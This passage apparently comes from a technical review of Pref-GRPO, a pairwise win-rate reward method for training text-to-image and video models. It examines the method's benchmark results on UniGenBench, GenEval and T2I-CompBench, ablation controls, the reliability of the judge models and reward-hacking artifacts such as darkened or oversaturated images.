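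They also changed the reward. UnifiedReward-Flex names a winner on semantic alignment, visual quality and aesthetics as well as an overall winner. They average the three win rates for each image, normalize that average and the overall win rate separately, and combine the resulting advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = 0.7\,\hat{A}_i^{\text{dimensions}} + 0.3\,\hat{A}_i^{\text{overall}}.$$

This partly restores the information that a single ranking discards. An image that wins on every dimension now gets a higher reward than one that wins narrowly on two and loses on the third. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev without a KL penalty, scores rose on UniGenBench and on T2I-CompBench, another test of how well images match complex prompts:

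| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.39 | 48.57 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.87 | 49.13 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 68.89 | 50.10 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, overall win rate only | 71.13 | 50.32 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, combined reward | 73.95 | 51.37 |

Slightly less than half of the UniGenBench gain over UnifiedReward-Think came from the new judge, and the rest from adding the separate dimensions. The gains on T2I-CompBench were much smaller. A stronger generator, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, also gained less, rising from 78.93 to 81.54 on UniGenBench with UnifiedReward-Flex.

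The same approach works for video, with the judge comparing clips instead of images. On Wan2.1, an open-weight video model with 14 billion parameters, training with UnifiedReward-Flex as the judge raised the total score on the VBench benchmark from 80.81 to 83.08. VBench's measure of how much movement the videos contain rose from 58.6 to 70.8, but with UnifiedReward-Think as the judge it stayed almost unchanged at 58.3. On the newer Wan2.2, UnifiedReward-Flex raised the total score only from 80.0 to 80.5.

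Han and colleagues, a separate research team, used Pref-GRPO in their work on AesRM, a family of judges released in April 2026. They trained the judges on about 19,000 pairs of videos labelled by specialists from art academies. The judges compare lighting and colour, visual fidelity, and camera work, and they can call two videos equal on any of these. Allowing ties could reduce the problem of near-equal outputs, because the judge would not have to pick a winner.

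Han and colleagues used AesRM to train a five-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned the model on videos weighted by their rewards, and they also tried Pref-GRPO. They report that both methods improved the videos' aesthetics. Their experiments were designed to compare judges, so the results provide little evidence on whether win rates work better than scores.

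## UniGenBench and the reported results

Most of the evidence for Pref-GRPO comes from UniGenBench, which tests whether an image contains what the prompt describes. The benchmark has no test for darkness, oversaturation or similar damage, so a high score does not by itself show that a model has avoided reward hacking.

### How the benchmark works

For each of the 600 prompts, Wang and colleagues randomly drew a theme, a type of subject, and one to five testpoints, which are explicit requirements that the image must meet. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal model from Google, then wrote a prompt containing those requirements, and a separate note on how each one appears in the prompt.

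The testpoints cover ten dimensions: style, world knowledge, attributes, actions, relationships, layout, grammar, logical reasoning, text rendering, and "compound" prompts that combine several concepts. Six of these split further, for a total of 27 sub-dimensions. Grammar, for example, splits into pronoun reference, negation, and consistency across several objects.

The model under test generates four images per prompt. Gemini marks every testpoint in each image as met or not met and gives a reason. Each dimension's score is the percentage of its testpoints met, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the ten dimension scores. A testpoint therefore counts for more in a dimension that has fewer of them. The published percentages imply 87 testpoints for text rendering and 263 for actions, so one text testpoint moves the overall score about three times as much as one action testpoint.

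Gemini writes the prompts, specifies the requirements and marks the results. To check the marking, Wang and colleagues had five annotators judge 400 cases. Gemini agreed with the majority in 83% of them, with a kappa of 0.66, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Gemini's errors must depend on the image or the requirement. If the 17% of errors were random, a flawless generator would score only 83, but the best models now score above 95. Random errors would also shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.6. If Gemini's errors also depend on an image's style, they could favour one training method over another.

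### The extended benchmark and current standings

In *UniGenBench++* (October 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues added Chinese versions of the prompts and longer versions with up to ten testpoints. They also trained an offline judge on about 300,000 of Gemini's evaluations so that others can run the benchmark without access to Gemini.

The model ranking in the original paper is now out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked first with a score of 92.77. Among open-weight models, Qwen-Image led with 78.81, followed by HiDream with 71.81 and the Pref-GRPO version of FLUX.1-dev with 69.46.

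In late July 2026, the top entry on UniGenBench's leaderboard for short English prompts was from December 2025 and scored 95.77. The revised *UniGenBench++* paper reports the same score for GPT-4o-1.5, a newer OpenAI model. The best open-weight model in that paper, FLUX.2-dev, scored 84.76. GPT-4o-1.5 has little room to improve on text rendering, where it scored 97.39, but it scored only 88.76 on logical reasoning.

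### Results on FLUX.1-dev

Wang's team trained FLUX.1-dev on 64 Nvidia H20 GPUs, using 5,000 prompts from the same pipeline that produced UniGenBench's test prompts. UniGenBench therefore measures performance on prompts similar to those used in training. Other teams built GenEval and T2I-CompBench, which are a better test of whether the improvement extends to other kinds of prompts.

| Reward used to train FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
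|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

Pref-GRPO leads on all three, but its advantage over UnifiedReward shrinks from 5.84 points on UniGenBench to 3.25 on GenEval and 1.65 on T2I-CompBench.

The gains on UniGenBench are uneven. Compared with UnifiedReward, Pref-GRPO scored 12.69 points higher on text rendering, 12.04 higher on logical reasoning and 10.11 higher on compound prompts. These three dimensions account for 60% of the overall gain. World knowledge and grammar each improved by less than a point. On GenEval, the score for giving each object its own colour rose the most, from 49.50 to 57.25.

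The GenEval column probably mixes two ways of averaging. In the first version of the paper, the six category scores for the UnifiedReward run average 67.29, in line with its overall score, but those for the original model average 64.56, while its overall score is given as 62.92. Weighting every prompt equally, instead of every category, produces the lower figure. If both scores were category averages, Pref-GRPO's gain over the original model would be about 6 points instead of 7.6, and HPSv2 with CLIP would barely beat the original.

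Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. Evaluation also adds some variation. The revised paper gives the original FLUX.1-dev a UniGenBench score of 61.30 in one table and 60.97 in another. Bagel, another open-weight model, scored 61.53 in the Pref-GRPO paper and 59.91 in *UniGenBench++*. If all the verdicts were independent, the difference between two models' overall scores would have a standard error of roughly 0.75 points, much smaller than the 5.84-point lead.

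Automatic judges can still overstate or understate an improvement. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared a Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the original model on 398 new GenEval-style prompts. People labelled images for every prompt. The study measured how many images from the original model it takes to match one from the trained model. The trained model's advantage was larger when scored by an object-detection judge like GenEval's than when scored by people, and small or absent when scored by vision-language models. Pref-GRPO leads under both kinds of judge, so it probably follows prompts better, but the exact margins are less certain.

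### Is it the win rate or the judge?

Pref-GRPO differs from the UnifiedReward baseline both in using win rates instead of scores and in using UnifiedReward-Think as its judge. To separate the effects of these changes, Wang and colleagues ran a control experiment that computed win rates from UnifiedReward's scores. The higher-scoring image won each pair, and each image's win rate served as its reward.

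The control scored 64.32 on UniGenBench, compared with 63.62 for ordinary UnifiedReward scores and 69.46 for Pref-GRPO. Changing the objective alone accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84-point gain, or 12%. On GenEval, it accounts for 0.85 of 3.25 points, or 26%. The rest of each gain came with the switch to a different reward model.

A gain of 0.70 points is also small enough to be noise. By comparison, training with 16 sampling steps instead of 25 lowered Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench score by 1.34 points.

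However, the control may understate how well win rates can work. UnifiedReward often gives two images the same score, and the paper's formula counts a tie as a win for neither. UnifiedReward-Think picks a winner in every pair, so it can provide a signal even when UnifiedReward's scores are tied.

Wang and colleagues interpret the remaining gain as proof that comparing images is more reliable than scoring them. The experiment cannot show this, because the final step changes the judge model as well as switching from scoring to comparison. UnifiedReward-Think has had more training than UnifiedReward and writes out its reasoning, and either could make it a better judge even if it scored images one at a time.

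The paper lacks a control in which UnifiedReward-Think, or an equally strong judge, scores images pointwise. If training on those scores also brought FLUX.1-dev to around 69, the improvement would be mostly due to the judge, whereas a result near 64 would point to the pairwise comparisons. Another useful test would have the original UnifiedReward compare pairs directly, which it can do.

*Think Before You Score* (2026) describes a practical pointwise judge that reasons. It is trained partly on pairwise preferences but scores images one at a time, which avoids comparing every pair.

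The UnifiedReward-Flex experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the judge matters a lot. Replacing only the judge in those experiments raised the UniGenBench score about three times as much as replacing only the objective did in the control experiment. The follow-up used an offline judge instead of Gemini, so only the score differences are comparable.

### Evidence from other comparisons

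Other researchers have compared pairwise and pointwise rewards more directly, with mixed results. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a study of generated driving scenes, tested both kinds of reward model with the same frozen image encoder. The pairwise model predicted preferences correctly in 95% of test cases and the pointwise model in 91%. This supports the idea that showing a model two images together helps, but the difference is modest, and judging crops of vehicles is a much narrower task than judging images for arbitrary prompts.

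*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice for a language model. Its developers had a judge compare each answer with a fixed reference answer and found this worked better than pointwise scores, which covered only about a quarter of the reward range within each group. GRPO's usual normalization would correct for the narrow range, so some other weakness of the scores probably explains the difference.

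Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, came to the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned the same type of vision-language model once on annotators' scores from 1 to 5 and once on pairs in which annotators preferred one image. They then used each resulting model as the reward for training an image generator. Judging by sample images, the generator trained with the score-based reward produced finer textures and fewer artifacts. They attribute this to absolute scores recording how good an image is, not only which of two is better.

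This does not directly contradict Pref-GRPO. The experiment compared kinds of training data, and both reward models scored one image at a time during reinforcement learning, so it did not compare scores with win rates. The annotators also followed different instructions for the two datasets, so the label format may not be the only cause.

### Why the quality scores cannot settle the question

UniGenBench measures how well images match the prompt, so the small gain in the control experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect on reward hacking. Wang and colleagues point out, based on sample images, that the dark style produced by UnifiedReward scores already fades when they convert the scores to win rates. Measuring average brightness across all 2,400 test images would be a stronger test and require little effort.

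The paper also reports four automatic measures of image quality, and Pref-GRPO scores highest on each. Its aesthetic score is 6.52, against 6.13 for the original model and 6.31 for the UnifiedReward run. But the HPSv2 model also beat the original on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, despite its oversaturated images. Because these scores can rise even when images are visibly damaged, Pref-GRPO's higher scores are weak evidence that its images are undamaged.

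In follow-up experiments, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained FLUX.1-dev separately on HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore. All three runs raised the PickScore, UnifiedReward and aesthetic scores but lowered the UniGenBench, GenEval and T2I-CompBench scores. Prompt-following tests may therefore be better at revealing problems with this kind of reward.

None of the published averages reveals the problem with training on UnifiedReward's scores. In the original experiments, the trained model beat the untrained model on all three prompt-following benchmarks and all four quality measures, even though its images had darkened.

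The model trained to maximize the UnifiedReward score reached only 3.14 on it, compared with 3.20 for the win-rate control and 3.26 for Pref-GRPO. This is also surprising, because a model that had hacked UnifiedReward should score very highly on it. The evaluated checkpoint may come from before the worst over-optimization, or training on raw scores may have been less effective.

*GOPO* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation. It compares ordinary GRPO with a method that uses only the ranking of the rewards, training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with the same reward model in both cases. The ranking method achieved consistently higher average rewards on training and validation prompts. Rankings may therefore help optimize a model for its reward more effectively, which is different from protecting it against a flawed reward.

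A direct test would be to ask people which model's images they prefer. Wang and colleagues report no such study. Their annotators checked Gemini's verdicts but did not compare the trained generators. Such a test can be small. In *HPSv3++* (2026), 12 annotators compared images for 100 prompts from two versions of Qwen-Image that differed only in the reward model used to train them. They preferred the version trained with the newer reward model in 77.5% of comparisons.

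### Adding CLIP and adding noise

Wang and colleagues also combined the win-rate reward with CLIP scores. This raised the UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 70.02 and the GenEval score from 70.53 to 71.26, but slightly lowered all four quality measures, with UnifiedReward, for example, falling from 3.26 to 3.18. They saw no reward hacking in the sample images and suggest that pairwise preferences can limit the hacking of a score-based reward. The UniGenBench gain of 0.56 is too small to be convincing from a single run.

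In the revised paper, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random to test how well Pref-GRPO tolerates mistakes by the judge. The UniGenBench score fell by 1.54 points to 67.92, still 4.30 above the UnifiedReward baseline. In the table for this test, the row labelled "HPSv2+CLIP" mistakenly repeats the figures for HPSv2 alone. The correct UniGenBench score for the combination is 61.81.

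The result is less reassuring than it looks. If an image would normally win a share $w$ of its comparisons, random reversals change its expected win rate to

$$0.9w + 0.1(1-w) = 0.1 + 0.8w.$$

Better images still have higher expected win rates, and normalization removes both the added 0.1 and the factor of 0.8. The extra randomness remains and makes up about 16% of the variance in win rates for a consistently ranked group of eight, but it largely averages out over many prompts.

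The reversals also lower accuracy only modestly when the judge already makes many mistakes. UnifiedReward-Think is 72% accurate on GenAI-Bench, and reversing 10% of its verdicts would lower that to about 68%.

A consistent bias is more dangerous than random errors. If the judge made the same number of mistakes but always in favour of the more saturated image, a saturated image might overtake a better one in the expected order. An experiment could test for this by reversing verdicts only when the change favours the more saturated image, rather than at random.
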